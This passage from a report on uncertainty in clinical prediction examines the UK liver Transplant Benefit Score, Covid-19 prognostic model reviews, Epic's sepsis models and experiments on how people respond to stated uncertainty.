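CURA roughly halved the score in the first row, but a model that had learned nothing about individual patients would have scored even better. Since CURA ranks patients well on the two tasks about death, the problem must be the size of its estimates. A likely reason is that the researchers gave rare events extra weight in training, which helps a model detect them but raises its risk estimates. Ordinary recalibration on held-out patients might correct much of this. The main experiments compare CURA with two other methods that average several predictions, but not with recalibration.

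Wang and colleagues also measured false reassurance, their term for the share of patients who had the event although the model had given them a risk and an uncertainty score that were both below 0.1. CURA had the lowest rate on four of the five tasks. But an uncertainty score below 0.1 corresponds to a risk below about 1.3%, and the average risk of death within seven days is 0.88%. A patient with an average risk therefore counts as falsely reassured if they die, even if the estimate was correct. A model can also lower its rate by raising its risk estimates for all patients.

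In Miller's *Clinical AI that is more honest about what it doesn't know*, an article from the researchers' university, Wang takes the original models' near-zero uncertainty as a sign of overconfidence. But when fewer than one patient in 100 dies, near-zero uncertainty is right for most patients. The better evidence for CURA is its performance when doctors review only the uncertain cases. For most ways of dividing the cases between the model and doctors, CURA missed fewer deaths within seven days than the other methods did.

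CURA's uncertainty score has the same weakness as the one in the Alzheimer's model, because it depends only on how close the estimated risk is to 50%. A patient with an estimated risk of 1% gets a low uncertainty score even if the note leaves out the most important test. The researchers did not test CURA on notes with facts deleted, so we don't know whether it would respond to missing facts.

### Checks outside the language model

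A hospital could have a prediction model do the calculation and a language model explain the result, as Kuo and colleagues favour, but the explanation may still misstate the result. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well language models put predicted risks and their uncertainty into words. The models were generally consistent, but their words didn't match the numbers well, and they did worse with uncertainty than with risk. The study concludes that starting with good statistics isn't enough to fix this.

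A simple rule can also check whether the facts are sufficient. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes such a check for suspected appendicitis, using the Alvarado score, which adds up points for eight findings. A program searches the case description for these findings by keyword, without a language model. If some are missing, it calculates the lowest and highest scores the patient could have, like the worst-case bounds for the patients still on the ward.

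In one fictional case, a language model made a confident diagnosis, but the possible scores ran from 3 to 8. That range included both low and high risk, so the check flagged the diagnosis as unsupported. In another case, one blood count was missing, but all the possible scores, from 7 to 9, counted as high risk, so the check flagged nothing. It caught all three overconfident diagnoses in the study without a false alarm, but three cases are far too few to estimate how often it would fail. It works only for conditions that have an established score, and only when the missing fact is one of the score's inputs.

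## A system in use: predicted survival and the allocation of livers in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom allocates many donated livers using the Transplant Benefit Score, which predicts how much longer each patient on the waiting list would live with a particular liver than without a transplant. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. A regression-based algorithm far simpler than a language model calculates the score, but few survival predictions have such direct consequences. If it ranks a patient too low, the patient's hospital doesn't receive the offer, and the error may go unnoticed.

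NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, introduced the score in March 2018 as part of its National Liver Offering Scheme. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that livers previously went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and that the centres chose patients by estimated need. The scheme covers livers from donors who died of a brain injury. Centres still choose who receives a liver from a donor whose heart had stopped.

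### How the score works

The score subtracts one prediction from another:

$$\mathrm{TBS} = \int_0^5 S_{\text{with}}(t)\,dt - \int_0^5 S_{\text{without}}(t)\,dt$$

Here *S_with(t)* is the patient's predicted chance of being alive *t* years after receiving this liver, and *S_without(t)* is the predicted chance of being alive after *t* years without a transplant. The area under each curve is the expected time alive during those five years, which is at most about 1,826 days. If a patient is expected to live 1,600 days with the liver and 900 without it, the score is 700.

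Both predictions come from Cox models, with one pair of models for people with liver cancer and another for everyone else. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 facts about the patient, including age, type of disease and several blood results, and six about the donor, such as age and diabetes. The organisation recalculates the scores for each donor, so a patient can come first for one liver and third for the next. The calculation uses the latest information hospitals have sent, so NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* (2025) reminds them to send accurate updates regularly.

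Some patients bypass the score. Those in immediate danger come first, and a random draw reserves about 10% of the remaining livers for people with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching. These livers are offered first to those who have waited longest. Doctors can also turn down a liver. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that 4,419 livers were offered to patients ranked by the score between March 2018 and September 2025, excluding the first wave of Covid-19. Hospitals transplanted 2,389 of them into patients the scheme had named. Many of the others went through a faster process in which centres choose the recipient.

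### Age and the five-year limit

In 2024, researchers published a study of how the score affects people of different ages. They combined blood results and ages from patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023 with representative synthetic data. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. The table shows the median for each age group. UKELD and MELD measure the severity of liver disease. The United Kingdom uses UKELD, and several other European countries use MELD.

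| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity on UKELD | 56 | 56 |
| Severity on MELD | 16 | 16 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older patients' scores were almost twice as high as the younger patients', although the two groups were equally ill on both measures. The scores differ slightly from the gaps between the predictions because all the figures are medians. Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients would have needed a UKELD above 60, which counts as highly urgent. The researchers found no such priority by age in the American system or in Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in several European countries.

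The five-year limit explains why the predictions with a transplant are so similar. The predictions for both groups are close to the maximum of 1,826 days, and the score doesn't count survival beyond that. Suppose a 35-year-old would live 30 years with a new liver and three without it, and a 65-year-old would live 12 years with it and one without it. The transplant would give the younger patient 27 more years and the older patient 11. But within the first five years, the younger patient gains only two years and the older patient gains four, so the older patient gets the liver.

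PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, explains that the scheme predicted survival over five years because longer-term data were lacking when it began. This was statistically reasonable, since a 30-year prediction would have relied heavily on assumptions. But leaving out the later years also affects who gets a liver, and the groups argue that it underestimates the benefit to younger people. They want the scheme to consider giving more weight to later years now that more data exist.

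Because the score does not count the benefit of later years, nearly all of the gap between the age groups comes from predicted survival without a transplant, which differs by 598 days. Predicted survival with a transplant differs by only 26 days. Part of the 598-day difference may be real, since a 65-year-old may well be more likely to die than a 35-year-old with the same blood results. A younger patient who can safely wait also has a chance of getting a later liver. The case for favouring older patients therefore depends on how well the score predicts survival without a transplant, which is harder to check than its prediction of survival with one.

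### What the waiting-list records leave out

Most people on the list get a transplant, after which nobody can observe how long they would have lived without one. NHS Blood and Transplant's paper *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) describes the methods behind an update of the score. The model treats patients as censored if they get a transplant, improve enough to leave the list or are still waiting. It counts both deaths on the list and removals due to deterioration as events.

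During the years the records cover, livers generally went to the patients in greatest need, so the waiting-list records of the sickest patients tended to stop just when they were most likely to die. The methods paper acknowledges that treating these patients like any others who left the list would overestimate survival on it. The statisticians therefore gave extra weight to patients who stayed on the list even though people with similar features often got transplants. The weights could correct only for the features in the survival model, and they led to wide confidence intervals. The statisticians later chose which factors to keep in the updated models using analyses without the weights.

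This could distort the comparison between age groups. Suppose hospitals hurried to transplant young patients who were getting worse, but judged some older patients in the same condition too frail for surgery. The young patients' records would end with a transplant, before they could die. The older patients would die or come off the list, and the model would count both as events. The model would then overestimate how long young patients survive without a transplant. The Edinburgh researchers warn that biases in the waiting-list data may limit the accuracy of the predictions, but nobody can tell from the records alone how large this effect is.

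The records also contain little information about long waits, because the vast majority of patients get a transplant, die or leave the list within two years. This affects the estimates for younger patients more. The first two years can contribute at most 730 days to a survival estimate, so at least 131 of the younger group's 861 days must come from later, when data are scarce. The older group's 263 days depend much less on that later period.

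About 20% of the records also didn't show whether the patient was in hospital or receiving kidney support, because the registration form didn't include these questions until September 2007. The statisticians used multiple imputation to draw 21 plausible values for each gap. Fitting the model 21 times would have taken too much computing, so they kept only the most common value, having chosen an odd number of draws to avoid ties. This turned multiple imputation into single imputation. A patient whose draws were 11 to 10 in favour of "outpatient" went into the model the same way as one whose draws were all "outpatient". The method probably also undercounted patients in hospital and patients on kidney support, because there were few of either on the list.

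### Patients with liver cancer

By November 2019, the scheme's monitoring committee had heard concerns that patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the main type of liver cancer on the list, were getting few offers. The committee that advises on liver transplants set up a working group to examine the score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a results paper with the same title as the methods paper, reports the group's simulations. In the scheme's first full financial year, cancer patients made up 21% of the list and received 12% of the transplants that the group examined. When the group simulated the scheme by strictly following the score, cancer patients came first for only 5% of the livers.

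Much of the trouble came from how the scheme handled the year a patient joined the list. The models included that year because survival had changed over time. The data had no matching year for patients who joined in 2018, so the scheme treated new patients as if they had joined in the earliest year, which was 2006 for most patients and 2009 for those with cancer. The predictions depended heavily on this choice, and its effect differed between patients with and without cancer.

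The working group ran 14 versions of the score on the same 1,194 patients and 559 donors. The table shows six of them.

| Version | Records used | Year assigned to new patients | Livers with a cancer patient first | Estimated deaths and removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the score then in use | Up to 2012 | Earliest | 26 (5%) | 49 |
| 4 | Up to 2016 | Earliest | 15 (3%) | 51 |
| 5 | Up to 2016 | Latest | 116 (21%) | 45 |
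| 9 | Up to 2016 | Earliest group of years | 98 (18%) | 47 |
| 10 | Up to 2016 | Latest group of years | 126 (23%) | 42 |
| 14, the group's choice | Up to 2016, plus published survival data | Latest group of years | 82 (15%) | 48 |

Versions 4 and 5 used the same patients' records and differed only in the year assigned to new patients, but cancer patients ranked first for nearly eight times as many livers in version 5. Across all 14 versions, the number of livers for which cancer patients ranked first ranged from 13 to 131, while the estimated number of deaths and removals ranged from 42 to 52. Comparing the versions by deaths and removals alone would have shown little difference, although the choice of version could determine whether a patient with cancer received a liver.

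The group considered fairness as well as survival when it chose a version. It rejected versions 1, 2, 4 and 6 because cancer patients came first for less than 10% of the livers. It also rejected version 10, which had the fewest deaths, because cancer patients' share of the livers exceeded their 21% share of the list. These judgements are defensible because the data couldn't establish which survival curve was right, but they make the final score partly a prediction of survival and partly a decision about how many livers each group of patients should get.

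Because the group still distrusted curves based on so few patients with long waits, it replaced them with curves from published studies. For patients without cancer, it took a typical 51-year-old man on the list and applied published short-term death rates day by day for five years. For those with cancer, it used the survival of people in another study whom doctors had considered suitable for a transplant but who never had one. Both substitutes are plausible, but the first assumes that a patient's disease stays equally severe for five years, and the people in the second may have gone without a transplant for reasons that also affected their survival.

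The group expected its choice to move livers towards older people, and attributed this to cancer patients being older. In the simulation of version 14, people in their sixties received 43% of the livers, compared with 37% in reality, and they made up 32% of the waiting list. The age of cancer patients seems to be an incomplete explanation, because the simulation had 32 more recipients in their sixties than in reality but only 16 more with cancer. Some of the difference may be because the simulation always followed the score, whereas real centres sometimes chose another patient.

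NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates and survival curves on 4 October 2022. In March 2023, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to *The Lancet* by Attia, Rowe and colleagues, criticised the score and called for more transparency. On 23 May 2023, after discussions in two of its committees, NHS Blood and Transplant removed the effect of being in hospital from the score for patients without cancer. Being in hospital was one of the two factors with imputed values, and the statisticians had found it a significant predictor of survival. Two years later, the patient groups were still asking whether the 2022 update had helped people with cancer as intended.

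### Whether fewer people die waiting

The best argument for the scheme is its early record. Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in its first two years, while survival after transplant did not get worse. Survival from the day a patient joined the list improved. Before the launch, they had simulated several ways of allocating livers, using patients whose records had not been used to build the models. Ranking patients by the benefit score did better than ranking them only by their predicted survival without a transplant or only by their predicted survival with one.

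Allen and several co-authors had helped to develop the scheme. A comparison of the years before and after its launch also can't isolate the effect of the score. The scheme replaced regional sharing with national sharing as well, which could have saved lives under almost any ranking. Still, these results make it unlikely that the scheme as a whole did serious harm to survival in its first two years.

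In the years before the scheme, between 10% and 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to the ninety-month review. In the periods since, this share has ranged from 6% to 12%, so the early improvement did not last throughout. The Covid-19 pandemic disrupted transplants during some of this time, including a period in 2020 when centres could give livers to any urgent patient rather than the one the scheme had selected. Survival one year after transplant has not changed significantly.

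Even a lasting fall in deaths would not show that the individual predictions were right. Total deaths could fall while young patients waited longer than they should, and a death count would omit someone who spends three years too ill to work. As the Edinburgh researchers argue, judging the scheme requires other measures as well.

The scheme also creates its own selective labels problem, because patients predicted to die soon without a transplant are more likely to get one. Anyone updating the score will have to estimate survival without a transplant from patients who ranked lower and those for whom no suitable liver was found in time.

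Mistakes in running the scheme can also affect its results. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change to the liver scheme that altered how many patients appeared as named candidates. NHS Blood and Transplant removed the change after eight days.

### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant carried out a formal review of the scheme, and PSC Support's *NLOS* invited patients to hear the draft recommendations in online meetings on 23 September 2025. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in relatively young adults. Its response to the draft, PSC Support's *NLOS*, describes the main proposals:

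- The score should measure need, using quality of life and other clinical factors as well as UKELD.
- The scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable.
- Patients should be able to appeal against their priority, and this should start immediately.
- Patients with cancer or variant syndromes should join a single system with everyone else, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses.
- There should be a tool for calculating scores.

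A score based on need would avoid predicting survival after transplant and would probably predict over a shorter period, for which the data are better. But it wouldn't necessarily remove older patients' advantage. Nearly all of the gap in the Edinburgh study came from the predictions of survival without a transplant, which are a measure of need. If the new score kept only those predictions, older patients would have almost the same advantage. If it used UKELD alone, the gap in the study would disappear, since both groups had a median UKELD of 56. The proposal on age therefore matters at least as much to younger patients as the switch from benefit to need.

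The review found few validated ways to measure quality of life in this setting, so it would be difficult to add. PSC Support accepts this but considers such measures essential. It also wants centres to keep control of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped until the new system has proved fair, because doctors have used these livers to help patients whom the score disadvantages. The charity was particularly concerned that some agreed changes had still not happened after more than five years.

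By the end of 2025, the proposals had not replaced the score. The allocation policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 still ranked patients by transplant benefit and used their age. In November, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reported that work on the likely impact of the recommendations was under way. Manas (2025) then announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished its review and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe, a liver specialist in Leeds, had served on the group that updated the score and had co-written the critical letter in *The Lancet*.

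### What patients and clinicians heard about the uncertainty

NHS Blood and Transplant's public description of the scheme, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, says that it helps place each liver with "the patient most likely to benefit from it", but doesn't mention that the predictions are uncertain. Under the allocation policy, the computer calculates scores to five decimal places to avoid ties. The score is in days, so the last decimal place represents less than a second of life. This is harmless for breaking ties, but the ranking rule treats a lead of one day the same as a lead of 500 days.

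Clinicians could find much more in the committee papers, which NHS Blood and Transplant posts online. The two papers from 2021 report the wide confidence intervals, the shortage of data beyond two years and the effect of changing the assigned year. They also warn that the estimates of survival on the list may be unreliable. But they are written for specialists, and a doctor would need some statistical training to work out which patients had scores that were probably too low.

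Patients got a more candid explanation during the review. In March 2025, the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) asked them to complete a survey about the scheme after reading a set of questions and answers. The trust told them there that it is hard to predict how long someone will live with or without a transplant, and that the figures are a "best guess" from similar patients that "doesn't consider differences between people". It added that benefit is the hardest to assess of the three possible goals (need, making the most of the liver, and benefit).

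The same explanation is unclear about what the score measures. In one place it describes the score as the extra days of life a transplant gives, and in another as the difference in the chance of being alive after five years. Patients can rank differently on these two measures. Suppose two patients would both be certain to live at least five years with a transplant, but without one, the first would die after one year and the second after four. The transplant raises both patients' chance of being alive at five years from 0% to 100%, but within that period it gives the first patient four extra years and the second only one.

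The patient groups complained that the weight of each factor was unclear and asked for an independent review of the calculation. The published list of factors can mislead. The October 2025 policy states that the type of donor currently has no effect, but it still lists whether the patient is in hospital without stating that this stopped counting for patients without cancer in 2023.

An interval around each score would show the uncertainty, but it might not change who gets the liver. A donated liver has to go to someone within hours, which leaves no time for more tests. If the errors are random, offering the liver to the patient with the highest estimate is still the best choice on average, and a patient whose score is too low for one liver may score higher for the next. An error shared by everyone of the same age or diagnosis is more serious, because it recurs with every donor and can keep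 the same people waiting. The usual interval for a patient's score would not reveal such an error, but the working group's comparison of 14 versions did so by changing the assumptions and counting how many livers went to each group.

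## Checks in new hospitals: Covid-19 and sepsis models

Suppose a team uses 10,000 records from its own hospital to build a model that predicts death from pneumonia. The model gives some patients a risk of 20%, with an interval from 18% to 22%. A second hospital uses the model and finds that 30% of its patients with that estimate die. The interval can miss the true figure by this much even if it was calculated correctly, because it covers only the uncertainty from sampling patients at the first hospital.

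A model may be developed at one hospital and used at another that starts treatment later, takes longer to return blood counts, or admits people only when they are sicker. The first hospital's records don't show these differences. External validation can reveal the resulting error because it compares the finished model's estimates with outcomes for people from a place or time that the developers didn't use.

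### The review of Covid-19 models

Researchers published hundreds of Covid-19 models in the first year of the pandemic. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) reviewed them and was updated until 2022. The final version has 606 entries for prognostic models, which predict who will fall ill or how an illness will develop. Of these entries, 381 are new models and 225 are tests of existing ones, so some models are counted more than once. The review rates 545 entries (90%) at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk.

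A rating of high risk of bias means that a study's methods probably made the model look more accurate than it is. It doesn't mean that anyone tested the model elsewhere and found that it failed. The most common fault, in 67% of cases, was too few patients. The median new model was based on 414 patients, of whom 74 had the event. Almost half of the studies mishandled missing data. For 127 models, the researchers dropped every patient with a gap in the record, and for 205 they didn't say how they had handled the gaps. Only 26% of the models had a calibration plot.

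Some studies also left out patients who had neither recovered nor died when data collection ended, which distorts the death rate. Wynants and colleagues found this in five of the 14 prognostic studies in their review's first update, from April 2020, and in 11% of the 107 prognostic models in the third update, which covered papers up to July 2020. The final version mentions the practice but gives no count.

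In April 2020, early Covid-19 prognostic models had reported AUCs of 0.85 to 0.99. The 4C Mortality Score, which a British team later built from 35,463 patients, had an AUC of 0.77 on 22,361 patients admitted later. The lower figure is much more believable because it comes from a test on so many new patients.

An early Chinese model by Xie and colleagues had an AUC of 0.98 in a second Chinese hospital. A British study then tested 22 models and scores on 411 patients at a single centre, and none had an AUC above 0.78. Xie's model was still one of the two best at predicting death there, although its developers had left out the unresolved patients. A badly built model can therefore be useful for ranking patients, but its users can't know that until someone tests it.

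### The Wuhan rule

In *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, Yan and colleagues (2020) used blood samples from 485 patients in the Wuhan region to build a short decision tree for predicting death. The tree uses three blood tests: lactate dehydrogenase, which damaged cells release; C-reactive protein, which rises with inflammation; and the number of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. They reported that it predicted individual deaths more than ten days ahead with over 90% accuracy.

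Wynants and colleagues had assessed an earlier draft. The developers had built the rule from 375 patients, 174 of whom died, and tested it on 29 later patients, all severely ill, 17 of whom died. The rule identified 92% of the deaths, and 95% of its predictions of death were right. But 29 patients are too few to measure accuracy precisely, since 27 correct predictions out of 29 would be compatible with a true accuracy between about 77% and 99%.

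The test group was also unusual because more than half of it died. Based on the reported figures, the rule wrongly predicted death for about 7% of the survivors. If it worked equally well in a hospital where ten of every 100 patients die, it would flag about nine of those ten and about six of the 90 survivors, so only about 60% of its predictions of death would be right. A 10% death rate is plausible, since the rate among patients admitted with Covid-19 ranged from 8% to 46% across the studies in the final review.

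More seriously, the developers used each patient's last available blood results. These are usually returning to normal in patients about to go home and getting worse in patients about to die, so a rule built on them partly detects an outcome that is already under way. Doctors deciding on the day of admission who needs intensive care have only the first results, which may look much the same in both groups.

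A reanalysis of the Wuhan data found that the reported accuracy was probably too optimistic and that the rule's success in predicting deaths varied widely. *Replication of a mortality prediction model in Dutch patients with COVID-19*, by Quanjel, van Holten and colleagues, was one of several later tests of the rule on patients at other hospitals. A New York team judged the rule's clinical usefulness limited, and a French team reached the same conclusion for intensive care.

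These results are dated, because the review's last search for papers was in February 2021 and vaccination, new variants and better treatment have changed the risk of dying of Covid-19. Wynants and colleagues expected such changes to affect calibration most. A model from 2020 might still rank patients by risk fairly well today but give estimates that are far too high.

### The original Epic sepsis model

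Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American company whose software holds many hospitals' patient records, released a model to warn doctors about sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes.

In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues evaluated Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. The Michigan evaluation found an AUC of 0.63, according to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. With alerts set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. Its sensitivity was 33%,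 and it missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. An alert therefore raised a patient's probability of sepsis only from about 7%, the rate across all stays, to 12%.

Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests, from slightly worse than a coin toss to as good as Epic's highest figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) covers several of the company's models and finds that their AUCs in outside tests varied widely and were lower than Epic's own figures.

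### How a doctor's suspicion enters the score

At 10:00, a doctor suspects that a patient has sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. At 10:15, the model registers the antibiotics and raises the patient's score above the alert threshold. At 13:00, new blood results show organ damage, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. An evaluation that compares the alert with the formal time of onset would count the alert as almost three hours' warning, although the doctor already suspected sepsis before it.

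The original Epic model used antibiotics as an input. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) list this among the possible reasons for the model's poor results and for the gap between Epic's tests and outside ones. Kamran and colleagues measured the effect in a 2024 study. Dutta and colleagues report that the original model's AUC in that study was 0.62 when the researchers counted all its predictions and 0.47 when they counted only those made before treatment began. Nearly all of the model's ability to rank patients therefore came from predictions made after doctors had begun treatment, when a warning is least useful.

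Doctors' suspicions also affect which patients count as having sepsis. Both 2026 evaluations use the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires organ damage and a suspected infection. In practice, an infection counts as suspected if a doctor has ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If nobody recognises a patient's sepsis, the patient counts as not having it, and a model's correct alert would be counted as false. An alert may also lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organ damage has another cause, and those orders can cause the false alert to be counted as true. This is a milder form of the self-fulfilling predictions in the radiotherapy example.

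Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They think the effect was small, because the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change when the hospitals switched to a new model. But the hospitals were already using alerts from the original model, so the earlier rate may have included some of the same effect.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of using a single equation, and each hospital system can retrain it on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits to four American health systems that had each retrained it. In the table, each system's alert threshold is the score at which the model catches 60% of the sepsis cases it could have predicted.

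| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that were true | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because the model had no reliable score in time | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

On the same patients, the original model had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct. The new version was better at every site. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time the outside results broadly agree with the company's.

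The last row of the table comes from missing data. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. At Michigan, 30 of every 100 patients with sepsis met its definition during that hour, before they had a blood count, and the researchers excluded them. An alert that catches 60% of the remaining 70 catches 42 of the original 100. At Emory, the same calculation gives 54. A hospital that reads only "60% sensitivity" will expect more warnings than it gets, and the shortfall depends largely on how quickly its laboratory reports blood counts.

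The alerts are also less precise than the table suggests, because it counts each visit once even though a typical Michigan patient received 93 scores. Doctors would have to review 21 to 35 high scores for each one that correctly predicted sepsis in the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeated alerts for the same patient, which reduces the work but doesn't make any single alert more accurate.

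Dutta and colleagues ran the revised model without showing anyone its results, so that alerts could not change doctors' behaviour. It scored patients at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in the north-eastern United States, for more than five months in 2024. Across 198,494 visits, its AUC was 0.89 with the Sepsis-3 definition, 0.94 with the definition that the US government uses to judge hospitals' quality of care, and 0.85 with one designed for public health surveillance. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition, so a model that was perfect under one definition would still make errors under another.

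Much of the high AUC comes from easy cases. More than two thirds of the visits were by emergency department patients who went home, very few of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who are closer to the group doctors worry about, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

The scores run from 0 to 100 but are not risk estimates. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk of sepsis. However high they set the threshold, no more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis. When they treated the scores as probabilities, the expected calibration error was 0.05, or five percentage points. That is large relative to the 2.9% of visits that involved sepsis. Giving every patient a risk of 2.9% would have produced an error close to zero.

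The revised model seems to depend less on doctors' suspicion. When Wong and colleagues moved the deadline for a correct prediction earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUCs fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no drop for Sepsis-3 when they counted only predictions made before an order for antibiotics or a culture, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate order. That fall seems to conflict with their conclusion that the model lost no significant accuracy, though it may be due to a difference in the patients included. Another measure, which tends to rise when sepsis is more common, went up at the same time, so this analysis probably covered a sicker group whose members were harder to tell apart.

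Neither evaluation tested whether patients do better when doctors see the scores. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study of the Epic model that suggests they do. After a hospital introduced alerts based on the original version, the odds of dying from sepsis there fell by 44%. But that study identified sepsis from billing codes. Staff looking harder for sepsis will record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment doesn't improve.

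Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the revised version.

### What one hospital's result means for another

CURB-65 is a simple score that doctors used for pneumonia long before the pandemic. Five studies tested it on patients with Covid-19, and Wynants and colleagues list their AUCs as 0.58, 0.74, 0.75, 0.84 and 0.88. The score was the same each time, but the studies differed in country, outcome and quality. A hospital that had read only one of them could have rejected CURB-65 or relied on it, depending on which study it was.

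The Michigan result of 2021 has the same limitation. It gave other hospitals good reason to distrust Epic's figures and test the model themselves, but they couldn't use it to work out how large their own error would be. A hospital also can't correct its estimates using an error measured elsewhere. If a model overstates risk by ten points in one city, subtracting ten points in another could make accurate estimates wrong. Even with the retrained version, a threshold that works in one hospital may not suit another. In the table, Emory caught 60% of cases with a threshold of 37, but Michigan had to lower its threshold to 14 to catch the same share, so it would have caught fewer at 37. All four systems had retrained the model, so their results also don't show how it would perform in a hospital that skips this step.

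The error for an individual patient is harder to determine. At Michigan, 13 of every 100 patients flagged at the threshold had sepsis, but this average can't show whether a particular patient's score is too high or too low.

A silent trial like the one at Mass General Brigham lets a hospital measure a model's average performance on its own patients before doctors act on the scores. But performance in smaller groups remains uncertain because they have few cases. The 198,494 visits included 36 cases of Sepsis-3 in patients recorded as multiracial or of another race, and one case among the 1,397 women admitted from obstetrics.

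## Controlled experiments: how people use stated uncertainty

A well-tested model helps patients only if the people who read its estimates use them well. For Riley and colleagues' heart attack patient, a screen could show the doctor the 24% risk of death alone, with its interval of 8% to 58%, or with a note that it might be higher or lower. It could also show a label such as "low confidence". Researchers compare such versions by showing each one to a randomly chosen group and measuring what the group believes or does.

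Readers can over-rely on a system by following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting it when it is right. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, call these misuse and disuse. A display that simply makes people trust a system more will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. The most informative experiments therefore report separately what people did when the system was right and when it was wrong, but many experiments measured only trust.

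### Numerical ranges

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues report four online experiments with 4,249 members of the public. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global warming. In the unemployment text, one group read that an estimated 1,484,000 people were unemployed. A second group also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows each group's average ratings for all three topics.

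| What readers saw | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and verbal warning | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Readers noticed the uncertainty whether it was stated as a range or as a verbal warning, but only the warning clearly reduced trust. Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and the warning lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number.

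The result also held outside the laboratory, on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers rated an article that gave the unemployment rate in one of three ways. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure slightly less certain than those who saw only 3.9%, but trusted it about as much. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested ranges around Covid-19 statistics on 10,519 people. The ranges may have slightly reduced trust in the numbers but didn't affect trust in their source.

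Readers could see from the range how far off the number might be, but they couldn't get this from the warning. The experiments therefore favour a range over a vague warning, though not necessarily over a more specific one. Adding "estimated" before a number, the mildest wording, didn't make it seem any less certain.

In the second experiment, some readers saw a range half as wide as the original and others saw one twice as wide. The width made no clear difference to how uncertain the number seemed. This result is more worrying for risk estimates, because if doctors read intervals in the same way, they would treat 24% (8% to 58%) much like 24% (22% to 26%). Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that their readers had no context for judging whether a range was wide. Width may matter more for risks, because the limits of 0% and 100% give readers some context.

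There is less evidence on ranges around one person's risk. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports interviews with members of the public and primary care physicians about mock-ups of a personal risk calculator. Some participants found the range around the score unnecessary, possibly because they already assumed the score was uncertain. But doubts about the accuracy of the underlying data, which a range doesn't address, did seem to reduce their trust. Interviews can't show whether the range would have changed anyone's decisions.

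### Words such as "likely"

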